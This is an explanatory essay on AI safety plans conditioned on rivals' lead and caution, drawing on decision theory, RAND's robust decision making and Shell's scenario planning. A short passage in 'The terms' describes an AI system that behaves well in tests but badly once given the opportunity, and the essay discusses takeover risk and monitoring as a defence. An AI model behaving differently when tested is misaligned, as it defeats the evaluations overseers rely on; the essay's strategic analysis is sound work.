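# Conditional AI safety plans that depend on what competing developers do

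## What it means to plan around competing developers

The companies that build the most capable AI systems compete with one another, and many of their employees think such systems could cause a catastrophe. How much a developer should slow down for safety depends partly on what its competitors are doing. A developer or government with a conditional safety plan prepares several courses of action and decides in advance which observations of its rivals will lead it to choose each one.

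Suppose a company could, within a few months, train an AI system able to do most scientific and engineering work without human help. Its safety staff want another year to find out whether the system would do what its makers intend. If the nearest rival is two years behind and usually holds its models back for testing, waiting costs the company revenue and delays any benefits from the system, but the company still finishes its checks a year before the rival catches up. If the nearest rival is two months behind and skips most of its tests, it will have a comparable system ten months before the company finishes its checks, so the first such system will come from the developer least likely to have tested it.

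Spending a year on safety work before deploying is a good plan if the rival is distant and careful. If the rival is close and careless, the same plan may do worse than two months of hurried safety work or an appeal to the government to halt both companies, depending on how much the hurried work achieves and whether the government would act.

### The terms

An AI system is aligned to the extent that it pursues what its developers intend. Alignment is hard to measure because a system that behaves well in tests may behave badly once it has the opportunity. A model can therefore be safe enough to sell and still carry a risk of much more serious harm.

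Takeover risk is the probability that AI systems gain power that people cannot take back. It is hard to define when this has happened. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, lists some candidate markers. An early one is the point at which a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, and a late one is more than a billion deaths. The group leans towards the early markers, although they are vague, because governments may lose the power to intervene long before the late ones occur. A developer that waits for unmistakable proof before changing course may likewise act too late.

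A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to reach the capabilities the developer has now. A rival's speed depends partly on the leader's. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if American companies halted. This is because it thinks much Chinese progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). A rival can also close the gap at once by stealing the leader's trained model.

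Caution is how much speed or profit a developer gives up to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Outsiders have to infer it from signals, which are observations that give possibly wrong information about a rival's capabilities or caution. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that his company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and was moving to the next stage as planned. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on such a public sham. Strategists at rival companies also have to decide whether the delay is real.

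A trigger is the observation or threshold at which a conditional plan calls for a different action.

### A list of actions and a rule

A conditional plan is a rule, fixed in advance, for what to do in each situation the planner might observe, rather than a list of actions like an ordinary plan.

The AI Futures Project's proposal contains both. The group wants the US government to engage in pacing, which means limiting the speed of capability progress so that safety work can keep up. The government would begin by temporarily pausing improvements to the most capable models. It would then either make companies devote, say, 70 percent of their computing power to outside customers and 25 percent to published safety research, or bar them from using models less than about nine months old for AI research. Finally, it would cap the level of risk that each company poses, as estimated by outside assessors.

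The cap follows a rule that depends on what China does. Regulators would set the cap at the level the United States could reach alone, respond in kind if China adopted similar regulations, and loosen it if China accelerated. The earlier items on the list would be the same even if China had no AI industry.

A list is a sequence of actions, while a rule is a function *f* that takes an observation *o* and returns an action *f(o)*. The observation may differ from the rival's true state, so a developer can have the right response ready for every kind of rival and still act wrongly because a signal misled it about which kind it faced. A single fixed plan is the special case in which *f* returns the same action for every observation. A conditional plan differs from improvisation because its rule is fixed in advance. A company that waits until the day to decide how careless its rival is will be deciding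 with its own revenue at stake.

### Action risk and inaction risk

A developer faces both action risk, the risk that its own AI causes a catastrophe, and inaction risk, the risk that someone else's AI causes one because the developer held back. Amodei (2026) describes the same dilemma in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he writes that not building the technology forgoes its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is "reckless".

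A small calculation shows where the rival comes in. Suppose a developer could deploy now, with probability *a* that its system causes a catastrophe, or do more safety work first and bring that probability down to *b*. During the delay a rival gets there first with probability *r*, and the rival's system causes a catastrophe with probability *q*. The risk of waiting is then

*r* × *q* + (1 − *r*) × *b* = *b* + *r* × (*q* − *b*)

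and waiting is safer whenever this comes to less than *a*. The lead governs *r*, and the rival's caution governs *q*. Because the two multiply, a short lead does no harm when the rival is as safe as the developer would be after its delay, and a careless rival does little harm when it is too far behind to arrive in time.

Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, supposed that things have about an 80 percent chance of going right if Anthropic moves quickly and about a 60 percent chance if another company does. On those numbers, he argued, stopping alone is a bad bet for Anthropic. In the formula, *a* is 0.2, *q* is 0.4, and *r* is 1 because a company that stops for good will certainly lose the race. Stopping therefore carries a 40 percent risk, compared with 20 percent for going ahead. But if the developer only delays, and the safety work would halve its own risk to 10 percent,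 delaying is less risky than going ahead as long as the rival has less than a one-in-three chance of arriving first.

The table keeps those figures and adds invented ones for rivals. A far rival has a 5 percent chance of arriving during the delay, and a near rival has a 90 percent chance. A careful rival's system carries a 10 percent risk, and a careless rival's system carries a 40 percent risk. Deploying at once carries a 20 percent risk in every row.

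| Rival | Risk if the developer waits | Question for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Far and careful | 10% | How much of the lead should it spend on safety, and when? |
| Far and careless | 11.5% | How long will the lead last, and what must be ready before the rival arrives? |
| Near and careful | 10% | How can the two slow down together? |
| Near and careless | 37% | Which of several poor options is the least bad? |

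The inputs are the weak part of this calculation, because each developer supplies its own estimates of *a* and *q* and has reasons to think well of itself. A company that puts its own risk at 1 percent and everyone else's at 40 percent will conclude that almost no delay is worthwhile, and if all the competitors reason this way, none of them will wait.

### The four kinds of rival

A developer whose only rival is far behind and careful has the easiest position, but it can still waste its lead. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently enough in the world to show the failures that researchers needed to study. He expects an extra year or two now to reduce the risk greatly. If he is right, a developer that slows capability work to do safety work while it is ahead will reduce risk more if it does so late rather than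 early.

When the distant rival is careless, delay alone doesn't remove the danger, because the rival will eventually build similarly capable AI with the same habits. The leader has to use the time to develop safety methods easy enough for a careless company to adopt, build defences against other developers' systems, and perhaps negotiate an agreement that can be verified. The leader also needs better security. The AI Futures Project judges that American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state, so if they race to build much stronger systems, China might steal them almost immediately.

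A close, careful rival looks harmless in the table only because the formula holds *q* constant. In practice, pressure from a close competitor may lead a careful company to behave like a careless one. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports their view that competitive pressure keeps any single laboratory from slowing down alone. Each company would be safer if all of them slowed, but it would lose by slowing alone and has no assurance that the others would join it. OpenAI, in a summary of its research on cooperation, argued that developers are more likely to take precautions when they are confident that competitors will do the same. Following that logic, one proposed pause described by Fudan University would have leading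 laboratories in several countries stop together, subject to verification.

When a rival is close behind and careless, the calculation favours going ahead, with a 20 percent risk against 37 percent for holding back. But it overstates the case for speed, because it treats the race as over once one developer finishes. A rival two months behind will still finish, and its system will be no safer for coming second. Finishing first helps only if the leader can use its own system, or the influence that comes with it, to stop or contain the rival's. Otherwise the world gets two dangerous systems. A developer that mistakes a careful competitor for a careless one and speeds up may also create the race it feared.

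### The field in December 2026

Real developers face several rivals at once, in different rows of the table. Three American companies are close together in the lead. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranks models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first, second and third on a composite test of capability. Chinese developers are some months behind. Amodei wrote in November, in a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models and rarely more than a few months apart from one another. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, points to export controls and a crackdown on distillation as pressures on the Chinese companies. But Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sets the three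 American leaders against a changing group of dozens of Chinese companies, so a developer with a comfortable lead over one can infer little about its lead over the next. Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic, for instance, had not released its Claude Mythos model when it disclosed in April 2026 that the model could find and exploit long-hidden software flaws, as Axios reports.

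### Who holds a conditional plan, and the tools for making one

A company controls its own training and releases and can make either depend on what its rivals do. Some companies already do this. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes safety policies that let a company lower its protections once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Other conditions concern the company's own technology. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that anyone could build AI safely. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so a company that guards its lead may be shortening the time everyone has.

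A government has more options than a single company because it can slow all the companies under its jurisdiction together. If an American company faces a domestic competitor that seems close in capability and careless, the US government can regulate that competitor, which leaves only foreign developers as the government's rivals.

A safety team inside a company has much less power, since it usually doesn't set the release date or the budget. It can still choose its research based on how much time competition is likely to leave, with one programme for a slow race and another for a fast one. The Plan A to E framework helps with this choice by matching plans to the available lead and political will.

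A plan of this kind can use three tools. An if-then commitment is a public promise that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay if they are not. Scenario planning means working out several detailed futures to test plans and find the signs that tell the futures apart. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher did this for four futures in a report that *We need breadth first AI safety plans* describes as the broadest yet. A quick fallback is an alignment approach that a developer can apply in weeks or months, knowing that it gives weaker assurance than the preferred one. One candidate, from Anthropic's alignment science blog, is to audit a model during training, rewind the training when signs of misalignment appear, and try again.

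## When several plans beat one best plan

Preparing a second plan takes staff time and computing power, and the developer may never use it. A second plan is worth preparing only if the developer would act differently against different rivals and can tell those rivals apart well enough to choose between the plans. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, quantifies both conditions.

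### What switching gains

Write *p(s)* for the probability that the rival is in state *s*, for instance careful or careless, and *u(a, s)* for the chance that action *a* avoids a catastrophe when the rival is in that state. A developer that has to choose one action without observing its rival can achieve at most

*V*(one plan) = maxₐ Σₛ *p(s)* × *u(a, s)*

A developer that observes the rival's state and then picks the best action for it achieves

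*V*(observe, then act) = Σₛ *p(s)* × maxₐ *u(a, s)*

The difference is the gain from a conditional plan, which decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information. It is never negative, because a developer that observes its rival can always ignore what it sees. It is zero when one action is best in every state, since information has no value to someone who will not change their decision, according to *Value-of-Information*, a set of Stanford lecture notes.

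This example uses made-up numbers. A developer thinks its rival is careful with probability 0.6 and careless with probability 0.4. It has a thorough plan, which is slow but works very well if nobody else rushes, and a quick plan, which works moderately well whether or not anyone else rushes. The table gives the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

| Course of action | Careful rival | Careless rival | Overall |
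|---|---|---|---|
| Always thorough | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Always quick | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Switch, with perfect observation | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Switch, with a signal that is right 80% of the time | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.688 |

The thorough plan is the best single plan, at 0.66, and perfect observation raises this to 0.74. The whole gain of 8 percentage points comes from switching to the quick plan against careless rivals, where it does 20 points better than the thorough plan. The developer faces a careless rival 40 percent of the time.

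Now suppose the signal identifies each kind of rival correctly only 80 percent of the time. The developer recognizes a careless rival with probability 0.4 × 0.8 and gains 20 points when it does, an average gain of 6.4 points. But with probability 0.6 × 0.2 it mistakes a careful rival for a careless one and loses 30 points by rushing, an average loss of 3.6 points. The net gain is 2.8 points.

If the signal is right less than about 69 percent of the time, following it is worse than ignoring it, because the quick plan beats the thorough one only when the rival is more than 60 percent likely to be careless. The developer initially puts that likelihood at 40 percent. A warning from the 80 percent signal raises it to 73 percent, which justifies switching to the quick plan. A warning from a 65 percent signal is still evidence of carelessness, but it raises the likelihood only to 55 percent, so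 the developer should stay with the thorough plan. Real signals about AI companies may not be accurate enough to justify switching.

The type of error matters too. A signal that detects only half of the careless rivals but wrongly flags 5 percent of the careful ones would gain 3.1 points, slightly more than the 80 percent signal. With these numbers, a developer with a small budget for watching its rivals should spend it on avoiding false alarms.

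Small drawbacks can cancel gains of this size. If keeping both plans ready lowers the chance of success by 3 percentage points against every rival, the developer's overall chance falls to 0.658, just below what the thorough plan achieves alone. The rule might also change the rival's behavior, since a competitor that expects the developer to rush may start rushing too. If adopting the rule raises the chance of a careless rival from 40 percent to more than about 47 percent, the developer would have done better with the thorough plan and no rule.

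These costs may seem to conflict with Good's theorem, which holds that it is always rational to gather reliable information before a decision if doing so is free. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, sets out the usual reply, that apparent exceptions involve some hidden cost of learning. A second team working on a plan that the company may never use is such a cost. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, argue that the theorem itself may be false, and that the better advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. A company with a conditional plan follows this advice, but one that monitors its rivals closely without ever deciding what it would do differently does not.

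A developer may also be unable to settle on a figure like 0.6, and may say only that the chance of a careful rival is between 30 and 80 percent. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem does not carry over to people whose beliefs are imprecise in this way. Looking first may therefore not be worthwhile for such a developer, even when it costs nothing.

### Playbooks and breadth-first plans

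Some writers on AI risk want to pursue several plans at once for a different reason. They doubt that anyone will know in time which plan is needed.

Holden Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023) distinguishes a plan from a playbook. A plan, in his sense, suits a goal like starting a company, where doing nothing guarantees failure and success takes several identifiable steps. He thinks AI risk is different because there is a fair chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if safety efforts barely grow. He therefore prefers a set of "plays" that people can try at the same time, doing more of whatever works. His four plays are alignment research, standards and monitoring, AI companies that are both successful and careful, and information security. He favours plays that help a little if they succeed a little, and that still help if everyone neglects the others.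 Better security, for example, might make stealing a model take several months, however badly alignment research is going. Karnofsky discloses that his wife is the president of Anthropic, which is relevant to his recommendation to help careful AI companies.

Whether a playbook makes sense depends on how the plays combine. Suppose three efforts each have a 10 percent chance of success, and a funder can raise one of them to 50 percent. If one success is enough to prevent a catastrophe, the overall chance rises from 27 percent to about 60 percent. If all three have to succeed, it rises from 0.1 percent to 0.5 percent, and the funder needs a plan that raises all three. Karnofsky recognises that people who think the default odds are very poor tend to want something more like a plan.

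A playbook that splits effort between plans helps only if the first half of the effort on each plan achieves most of the benefit. In the example of the two rivals, a developer that splits its effort evenly and gets results halfway between the thorough plan and the quick one scores 0.75 against a careful rival and 0.40 against a careless one. Its overall score is 0.61, worse than the thorough plan alone. If the split instead secured 0.85 and 0.45, the overall score would be 0.69, about as good as following the 80 percent signal, and the developer would not have to monitor its rival.

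Michael Dickens applies similar reasoning to a published plan in *We need breadth first AI safety plans*. A depth-first plan, in his terms, is a chain of steps that each depend on some condition, so that one false condition breaks the chain. In a breadth-first plan, action X works if condition A holds, action Y works if B holds even when A is false, and action Z works if C holds even when A and B are both false. His example of depth is the approach that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in April 2025. He considers it the best plan from any leading AI company, and he still counts eight conditions that must hold together:

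1. Capabilities improve at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. There is enough time to work out protections once stronger capabilities appear.
3. Google, or somebody else, can tell which level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests bring out dangerous capabilities where they exist.
5. The AI that helps with alignment research is itself aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or people can use it safely anyway.
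6. Google spends enough computing power on alignment research when it could do something more profitable.
7. An AI useful enough to solve alignment is not itself an existential threat.
8. An AI short of superintelligence is able to solve alignment.

If each condition had a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the rest, all eight would hold only 43 percent of the time.

The count probably makes Google's approach look more fragile than it is. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that capabilities will not leap far ahead of the computing power and research effort put into them, but they state that they do not rely on any limit to how fast progress comes in calendar time. They also treat an AI that does safety research as one possible use of their approach rather than its main target, and the last four conditions on the list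 matter most if Google pursues that use.

The conditions are also correlated. Gradual progress would make it easier to test models and prepare protections, so the conditions would all hold more than 43 percent of the time. Dickens accepts that the joint probability matters, rather than the number of conditions. But correlation also weakens his alternative. Three backups that each work half the time give an 87.5 percent chance that at least one works if their failures are independent. The chance is much lower if one event, such as a sudden jump in capabilities, would defeat all three.

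Dickens does find some breadth in Google's approach, because Shah and colleagues describe two lines of defence. Developers train the model to be aligned, and they also use monitoring and access controls to limit the harm if the training fails. Both defences run at once, so developers don't have to find out beforehand which one they need. The thorough and quick plans in the example can't be combined this way, because a developer can't spend a year on checks and also deploy after two months. A signal is useful only because the developer has to choose between them.

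### The case for a single plan

BlueDot's *What makes a good AI safety plan* requires a plan to answer who does what, when, how and why. A developer whose plan has two branches has to answer those questions for each branch. If it works out the thorough plan in detail but writes only a paragraph about the quick one, it has only one plan that meets this standard.

Developing both plans divides the staff. The 3-point loss in the example is arbitrary but not large, since moving a few of the best researchers off the thorough plan could easily lower its chance of success by that much. The loss applies against every rival, but the benefit comes only when the rival is careless and the signal detects it, which happens 32 percent of the time. Splitting the effort is easiest to justify when the second plan can reuse most of the work done for the first.

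Some preparation is useful however rivals behave, which is a good reason to fund it first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends investments that are valuable across scenarios, especially evaluation standards, monitoring infrastructure and safety research. It also warns that many of these preparations may not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right. Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, similarly looks for measures that help, or at least do no harm, according to many different views. He prefers not to base a plan on contested positions such as an indefinite pause or a race against China.

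In the example, suppose shared preparation adds 5 points to both plans against both kinds of rival. The gain from following the 80 percent signal is still 2.8 points. The developer would like to have both the preparation and the signal, but if it can have only one, it should choose the preparation.

Preparation can help even more if it improves the thorough plan where it is weakest. Suppose that better security, or an emergency arrangement with the government, raised that plan's score against a careless rival from 0.30 to 0.50. The thorough plan alone would then score 0.74 overall, as much as perfect observation achieves in the original example, and the developer would have no reason to switch.

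A single plan is also harder to misapply. Managers under commercial pressure might use the quick plan even when the signal indicates a careful rival. If they did so in more than about 22 percent of such cases, the developer would have been better off never preparing a quick plan. Managers might instead stick to the thorough plan despite a warning, but that would only reduce the gain from the signal, not turn it into a loss. Competition pushes companies towards speed, so they are more likely to overuse the quick plan, which is the more harmful mistake.

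A single plan's simplicity is less attractive when the plan depends on an assumption that may be wrong. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Google should plan mostly for continuous progress but also wants a plan for a sudden jump. He concedes that this second plan can't be as detailed as the main one, but it should still specify who can raise the alarm and what happens afterwards. It should also include strong commitments made in advance, because there will be little time and heavy pressure not to act. A rough second plan takes much less work than a full one.

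Another argument for a single plan is that the right action is the same whatever rivals do. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that only an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction the likely result of current AI development. They compare the halt with a US government project to win the race, continued light regulation, and a standoff in which countries slow one another down by threatening sabotage. They rate the halt as low risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium risk for locking in a bad regime. They rate no alternative better on any of the four. If the halt is the best action whatever rivals do, a conditional plan has no advantage over a single one.

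But these ratings assume the world has already reached each future. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of implementing a halt separately, as a drawback. A developer can't choose an international halt on its own, because other countries have to agree to it. Suppose a developer in the example puts all its effort into securing a halt. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.95 if the halt happens and 0.30 if it doesn't. Pursuing the halt beats following the 80 percent signal only if the halt is more than about 60 percent likely.

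Someone as pessimistic about alignment as Barnett and Scher might give the thorough and quick plans a 10 percent chance of success each, and put the chance of a good outcome after a failed attempt at a halt at 5 percent. The attempt would then be worthwhile even with only a 6 percent chance of succeeding. The disagreement is much more about how well alignment methods work than about how to respond to rivals.

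Even Barnett and Scher's proposal is partly conditional. They want to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development, and to use it if and when there is enough political will. They also look for ways to reach the Off Switch from each of the other three futures.

### Robust decision making

Almost all of these calculations need probabilities, and a developer may have no sound basis for saying that its rival is 60 percent likely to be careful. In such cases, it can use robust decision making to look for a plan that does tolerably well across a wide range of futures, rather than the plan that is best on average. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed this method at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Lempert, Popper and Bankes applied it to sustainable development in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*.

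*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes its method as running the usual analysis, which predicts the future and then finds the best plan for it, backward. Decision makers start with a plan and agree on their goals and main uncertainties. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time, and search the results for the combinations of assumptions that make the plan fail. The decision makers then amend the plan, judge whether the amendment is worth its cost, and repeat the process.

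RAND tried this with a water agency in Southern California that had written a 25-year plan without considering climate change. In nearly 120 of 200 simulated futures, the plan cost at least 20 percent more than the agency had estimated. These failures occurred when rainfall dropped, less of the rain reached the aquifers, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected, all at the same time. The analysts then kept the same near-term actions but added a rule that the agency would compare supply with demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap passed a preset threshold. This cut the failures to about 30. A fixed plan with every proposed improvement removed almost all of them, but it would have been harder to carry out. The agency chose the rule along with extra recycling and water storage, which left 25 failures.

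The agency's robust plan was itself conditional. The agency chose to do a little more at the start and watch for trouble, though it could have achieved the same robustness by doing even more at the start and never switching. An AI developer may face a similar choice between strengthening its main plan and preparing to change it.

RAND's work on terrorism insurance is closer to the problem of rivals, because the result depended on what future Congresses would do. Two government bodies had estimated that a federal insurance scheme would cost taxpayers money, assuming that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND's analysts varied those payments from nothing to full compensation and found that the scheme saved taxpayers money under a very wide range of assumptions. A developer could make the same kind of mistake if it assumes its rivals will carry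 on as before while it pauses.

Lempert and his colleagues often judge a plan by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available plan in a given future. The next table shows regret for the example with two rivals.

| Plan | Overall | Score against the worse rival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always thorough | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Always quick | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Switch on the 80% signal | 0.688 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
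| Switch on the 80% signal, at a cost of 3 points | 0.658 | 0.43 | 0.09 |

A developer that cares only about the worst case should always use the quick plan. One that wants to limit its regret should switch, even after subtracting the 3 points that made switching slightly worse on average. But regret overstates the benefit of switching, because a developer could also lower its regret without learning anything about its rival. If it chose between the two fixed plans by tossing a coin, its largest expected regret would be 0.15, lower than with either plan alone.

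The developer's best choice depends on how likely it thinks a careless rival is. If switching plans carries no penalty, following the 80 percent signal is best whenever that chance is between about 27 and 86 percent. With a 3-point penalty, the range shrinks to about 41 to 75 percent. Strategists who disagree about the rival can still agree on the plan if all their estimates fall within the range. Those who think a careless rival is less likely than that should keep to the thorough plan.

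Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine whether robustness is a sound basis for choosing. They note that the method's supporters accept ordinary averaging when the risks are well understood. Their main worry is that robustness may still rely on probabilities implicitly, since a planner who counts the futures in which a plan does well seems to treat those futures as equally likely. They think supporters may be able to answer this worry.

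They also find no guidance on how small a regret must be to count as small. In the example, a developer that requires a score of at least 0.50 against any rival must choose the quick plan, while one that accepts a regret of 0.20 can choose the thorough plan. There is also little evidence that the method leads to better decisions in the long run, because it is too early to see the results of the long-term policies that planners have chosen with it.

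Some authors have started to apply these ideas to AI. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that are robust and adaptable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a robust strategy for the United States. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the technology takes. It would not try to win or slow the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). This strategy could reduce the damage if a careless rival built AGI first, and so raise the thorough plan's lowest score without anyone having to observe the rival. But it is mainly a defence against conflict between states, and a developer would still need a way to align its own systems.

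Simulating competition between AI developers would also be harder than simulating a water supply. Analysts would have to make assumptions about how a company behaves when it falls behind, and they could not check those assumptions by running the model thousands of times. They could still use the runs to find which assumptions would change the developer's choice, and therefore which facts about its rivals are worth investigating.

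## Scenario planning as a way to choose the branches

A developer without a computer model of its rivals can write descriptions of a few possible futures and assess how each of its plans would fare in them. Companies and governments have used scenarios this way for more than fifty years, partly to decide which contingencies need their own plans.

### The method

Planners first choose the uncertainties that matter most to the decision and that they can't resolve before making it. They then combine these into a few consistent futures. *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the British government's science office (GO-Science) published in June 2026, combines six uncertainties about AI into five narratives. Even with only two possible values each, six uncertainties produce 64 combinations, so planners have to leave most of them out. They can drop combinations that contradict themselves and those that call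 for the same response as one they have kept.

Suppose an AI company is mainly uncertain about how far behind its nearest rival is and whether the government will impose the same safety rules on both companies. If the rival is 18 months behind, the rules hardly affect the company's choice, so the planners need only three futures: a distant rival, a close rival with shared rules, and a close rival without them. They then test each plan in all three.

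| Plan | Rival 18 months behind | Rival 2 months behind, common rules | Rival 2 months behind, no rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of thorough checks | Ends 6 months before the rival arrives | Ends in time, because the rival must wait too | Ends 10 months after the rival arrives |
| A two-month quick fallback | Wastes time the company could have spent on safety | Wastes the time that the rules provide | Ends as the rival arrives, with weaker assurance |

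The thorough checks are the better plan in the first two futures, so the company should switch only if the rival is close and no common rules are coming.

Finally, the planners list the signs that distinguish the futures. A strong new model from the rival would rule out the first future, but it would be equally likely in the second and third, so it would not settle whether to switch. A bill with enough votes to pass would be more useful. The sign would also have to come early, because if the company learned only after three months that the bill had failed, the rival would already have arrived.

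GO-Science leaves British government actions out of its scenarios so that it can use them to test what the government might do. A company should likewise limit its scenarios to things it can't control and keep its own choices in its plans. If it writes a scenario in which it slowed down and all went well, it has assumed that slowing down works instead of testing it.

### Kahn, Wack and Shell

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wrote scenarios in the 1950s to think through how a nuclear war might start and unfold. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) describes a similar practice that Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel developed in France. The Americans came to assign probabilities to their scenarios, while the French concentrated on what ought to happen. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell knew both schools but did neither, requiring only that a scenario be plausible.

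In 1965 Shell introduced a computerised planning system that looked six years ahead. Its managers soon wanted to look further, and an experimental study of the year 2000 suggested that power in the oil market would pass from buyers to sellers. Pierre Wack tried out Kahn's approach at Shell's French subsidiary, where he worked. Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that he and his colleagues combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the French government's policy on oil imports, into four futures. The exercise was little help because each future suggested a different, conflicting response and managers had no basis for choosing among them.

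The first scenarios for Shell's top managers, in 1971, had the same defect. One of the four continued existing trends. In the other three, oil-producing governments tripled their tax revenue, economic growth fell by half, or coal and nuclear power took business from oil. Shell's managers were used to risking up to $50 million on a single exploration project, but they could do nothing with these scenarios.

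Wack's team then studied what each main player wanted. They expected Iran's oil reserves to grow for five years and then shrink, as the country pumped more than the industry was discovering. Wack concluded that Iran would then try to raise its prices instead of its sales. Iran's policy had looked like an open question, but studying its interests made one answer much more likely. An AI company can study its rivals in the same way. A rival that has to show investors a better model before its money runs out will probably not slow down, whatever its safety staff recommend.

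Shell's planners issued six scenarios in January 1973, including one in which a shortage raised oil prices sharply, and two more about nine months later. Middle Eastern producers imposed an oil embargo that October. The editors who introduced Wack's article credited the scenarios with preparing Shell for a crisis, though not for its timing. They also pointed to 1981, when other companies stockpiled oil after Iran and Iraq went to war, but Shell sold its surplus before prices collapsed.

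These two successes are weak evidence because people picked them out afterwards, and a company that circulates six different futures will often have one that resembles what happened. Much of the history also comes from insiders. Wack directed the work, Wilkinson spent nearly a decade on the scenario team, and Kupers was a Shell executive. Still, Madureira, who studied forecasts of the 1973 crisis, concludes that Wack, his colleague Ted Newland and the American official James Akins did guess what was coming, and that their predictions almost succeeded.

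Companies can write scenarios and then fail to act on them. Shell's top managers largely ignored the company's scenarios in the 1980s, and according to Wilkinson and Kupers, Shell came close to shutting the programme down at least three times. The planners responded by interviewing managers about their worries before writing anything. One head of the team spent his first six months on more than 100 interviews of three or four hours each. Jefferson (2022) records that Shell's 1971 scenarios included a turn towards nuclear power and coal, and its 1974 scenarios a turn towards solar energy, but Shell is still mainly an oil and gas company.

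The team also learned to write fewer scenarios. It began with six or seven, then cut them to three, but managers tended to treat the middle one as a best guess. From 1989 it usually wrote two. A developer with three plans ready may likewise be tempted to choose the moderate one, even if it does badly against every kind of rival.

Shell's refusal to assign probabilities to its scenarios is a problem for conditional planning. A developer can use plausible scenarios to find plans worth considering, but it has to estimate how likely those scenarios are before it funds a second plan.

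### Signposts and tipping points

Shell's managers had futures but no rule for when to act on them. Two later methods make the connection.

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army. Planners start with an existing plan, list the assumptions it depends on, and pick out those that could fail during the plan's lifetime. For each of these they choose a signpost, an event or measurement that would indicate the assumption is failing. They also prepare shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which help if it turns out false.

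Suppose an AI company's plan assumes that every rival is at least a year behind. A signpost would be a rival's model that matches one the company finished only four months earlier. The company could protect its models from theft as a shaping action and keep a quick fallback ready as a hedging action.

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues proposed the other method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, in 2013 and illustrated it with water management in the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. Planners using it identify each measure's tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer achieves its goal. One example is the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water for dry summers. If droughts worsen and demand grows, current management of the lake will eventually leave farms short of water. The authorities could then use water more sparingly or store more of it by changing the lake's level,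 and each measure would suffice up to some degree of drought. The planners draw the measures as lines on a diagram resembling a metro map, with junctions where one measure can follow another. The map also helps them see when a choice made now would rule out a later one.

A tipping point is defined by a condition rather than a date, so planners who disagree about how fast the climate will change can use the same map. They disagree only about when they will reach each tipping point.

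A developer can draw a similar map with its lead as the variable. Suppose it is 18 months ahead and loses half a month of that lead every month. It would like to spend 12 months on thorough checks of its next system, which works only while the lead is at least 12 months. After that it could use shortened checks, which take five months, and then a quick fallback, which takes one. If even that becomes impossible, only a halt agreed between governments will do. Each course of action takes time to prepare, and the developer learns the size of its lead two months late. It must therefore begin preparing the next course when

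measured lead = tipping point of the present course + rate of loss × (preparation time + reporting delay)

| Next course of action | Needed when the lead falls below | Time to prepare | Measured lead at which to begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened checks | 12 months | 4 months | 15 months |
| Quick fallback | 5 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| Halt agreed between governments | 1 month | 18 months | 11 months |

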